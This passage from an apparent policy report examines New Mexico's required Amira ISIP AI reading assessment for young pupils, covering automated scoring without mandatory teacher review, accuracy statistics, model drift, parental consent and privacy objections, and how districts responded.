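New Mexico's case is more relevant because the software there produces a result about each child. In a memo to schools, the state's education secretary required all pupils from kindergarten to second grade (roughly ages five to eight) to take a reading test called Amira ISIP three times a year (Padilla, 2025, *School Year 2025–2026 Assessment & Accountability Program Requirements*).

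A child at a computer reads aloud, names letters or breaks words into sounds. The program uses speech recognition to find mistakes and chooses easier or harder tasks as the child goes along. The test takes about 20 minutes. It also estimates the risk of dyslexia, and labels a child "At Risk" if the score on that scale is 30 or higher. Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP User Manual* describes this label as a warning, not a diagnosis.

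The manual encourages teachers to use the results to form reading groups, plan extra help, and decide whether to continue or end that help. Schools can also use some results as evidence in special education plans. In most of these cases, a teacher still decides what to do. But the state requires a child whose score is not proficient to take the test every month, and no one has to agree that the extra testing makes sense for that child.

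The results may soon matter more, because a literacy law that New Mexico's governor signed in March 2026 requires schools to write to parents within 30 days if a test identifies a reading difficulty. Schools must also send monthly progress reports and a plan for reading at home, as Heubeck (2026) reports in *Why This Under-the-Radar Piece of Literacy Reform*. In a January analysis, the New Mexico Legislature expected the new testing system to start in 2027–28.

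### Does a teacher check the score?

According to the manual, teachers do not have to score any part of the test, and Amira Learning's page for New Mexico schools, *Amira ISIP*, advertises this as an advantage. Teachers can listen to recordings, read transcripts and override scores they disagree with, but they are not required to check. The company's staff check tests that the system flags, and within three business days they either accept the result or ask for a new test.

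A score that nobody flags or questions is therefore a solely automated decision, although usually a minor one. As with essay marks, a busy teacher is unlikely to question a wrong score that looks plausible. Teachers can order another full test to check an unexpected result, but if the program got words wrong because of a child's accent, it may do so again. It would be better for the teacher to listen to the child read.

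*AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a policy brief for state legislators, lists a 96% agreement rate between Amira and human raters. An average like this can hide large differences between groups. For example, the overall rate would be 96% if native English speakers read four-fifths of the words and Amira agreed with the raters on 98% of those words but only 88% of the words other children read. Amira Learning says in its *Statement on the Security of Student Data AI* that it tests accuracy by accent, dialect and language background at least once a year. New Mexico would need these results for its own pupils to know whether the program is less accurate for some groups.

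The brief also lists a 98–99% correlation on measures of reading fluency. That means the program ranks children in nearly the same order as people do, but it could still score everyone too low. If it counted ten words too few for every child, the correlation would be perfect, yet some children near the proficiency threshold would have to take unnecessary monthly tests.

### What parents knew and what they objected to

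Many parents seem to have learned about Amira only after their children had used it for a year. Sally DeRadke, whose child was about to enter second grade in Albuquerque, told Robbins that the program had collected her child's biometric data without her knowledge or consent (*School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*, 2026). She wanted the school to test her child for learning difficulties, but said, "I just don't want them using an AI tool to assess my child."

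In August, advocates gave Albuquerque's school board a petition with nearly 800 signatures to halt the program immediately. According to Jones, they worried about privacy and possible bias against children who are not native English speakers. They also complained that the district's opt-out form did not mention AI.

Thirty-five state legislators from both parties made similar complaints, writing to the education secretary that many parents had been "completely unaware" of the recordings. Romero (2026), in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*, reports that they wanted schools to get parents' consent before collecting data, except in unusual circumstances. They also warned of "model drift", meaning that the program's performance could change once children's recordings were added to its training data. Willis (2026), in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers*,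 reports that the company disputed these concerns.

Drift can affect scores as well as privacy. If the company updates the speech recognition between September and May, a child's reading may appear to improve partly because the program recognizes her speech better. The state could check this by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and having people score a sample of them.

Privacy was the most prominent objection, and the districts' responses reflect this. Santa Fe stopped using Amira on 30 July and planned to fall back on i-Ready, which does not record voices. I-Ready is also a computer program, so the district apparently did not object to software scoring the test. Los Alamos, which had concerns about accuracy as well as security, chose a reading test that a teacher gives in person. Willis (2026) reports in *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s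 future* that board members and parents in Las Cruces questioned the test's reliability even after the district had received confirmation that the company had deleted earlier recordings.

### The case for the tools

Young children cannot fill in a written reading test, so without software a teacher has to listen to them one at a time. At 20 minutes each, a class of 20 would take nearly seven hours, three times a year. With Amira, the whole class can take the test at once. The company also argues that consistent scoring avoids the bias of individual teachers, and that teachers can spend the time saved helping children who struggle.

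Early testing can also correct parents' impressions of how well their children read. Amanda Aragon Bernabe, who leads the advocacy group NewMexicoKidsCAN, told Heubeck that 88% of surveyed parents in New Mexico thought their fourth-grader read at or above grade level. She compared this with the 20% of the state's fourth-graders who scored as proficient on a national test. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the test's standard for proficiency is higher than grade level, but many parents probably do overestimate their children's reading. Bernabe was arguing for telling parents about test results, which a school could do with or without Amira.

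Officials in Albuquerque pointed to better reading scores. At the end of the 2025–26 school year, 34% of first-graders and 39% of second-graders were proficient, the highest shares since at least 2021. These scores are weak evidence that Amira helped, because the state had changed the test that year and there was no comparison group. Ortiz found that New Mexico had no formal process for evaluating AI tools in education, and that it was unclear how the state had vetted Amira before requiring it.

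The state education department's spokesperson, Janelle Taylor García, told Romero that the test is not generative AI or a chatbot and does not make decisions about teaching. This addresses the concern that children are chatting with a machine, but not DeRadke's objection to an AI tool assessing her child at all. On privacy, Amira Learning (2026) says it never uses student data to train public or third-party models, but that wording does not rule out using the data to improve the company's own models.

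Some New Yorkers also support wider access. Julie Samuels, head of the technology industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed the city's safeguards but wanted high-school students to have more time with AI tools to prepare for careers. The city argues that its pilot programs can give some students feedback while the teacher works with a small group. Responding to the case for AI use by younger children, Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that it benefits them, apart from research sponsored by AI companies.

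### Notice, consent and refusal

| | New York City | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The city promises to inform families whose children join a high-school pilot | Many parents did not know about the recordings, according to legislators |
| Consent | The policy does not require parents' consent for approved tools | Districts could authorise the program without asking parents; legislators want this to change |
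| Teacher's role | Staff must make grading and placement decisions | Software scores the test; a teacher may override the score and decides how to use it |
| Refusal | The city removed generative AI for younger pupils but describes no individual opt-out for older ones | The 2025 memo let no parent opt a child out; since August 2026 districts can use paper tests or seek a waiver |

In its *Amira Data Privacy* leaflet, Amira Learning points out that federal privacy law allows school districts to authorise services like Amira under certain conditions. A district can therefore act lawfully and still surprise parents. The literacy law's new letters may not prevent this, because a school could tell parents about a reading difficulty without mentioning that software scored the test.

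New Mexico's changes in August gave more choice to districts than to parents. By 1 September, 18 of the state's 189 school districts and charter schools had chosen other tests. Elsewhere, parents could still get a paper version only if their district offered one. KUNM's *THURS* (2026) reports that Albuquerque kept Amira but agreed to scale back voice recording and delete recordings of the test within 48 hours.

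Deleting recordings protects children's privacy but makes human review harder. A teacher in Albuquerque who doubts a score now has two days to listen to the child's reading, and a parent who hears about the result a week later has no recording to use in questioning it. Some districts may choose not to save recordings at all. A district could instead keep each recording until a teacher has confirmed the score and the parents have had two weeks to question it. It could also limit access to the people involved. If a family does not want any recording, a teacher could listen to the child read and score the test by hand.

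Albuquerque could also learn which objection matters more to parents, because it has reduced the recordings but kept the automated scoring. If it offered every family a paper test and asked those who chose it why, it could see how many were still worried about privacy and how many wanted a teacher to judge their child's reading.
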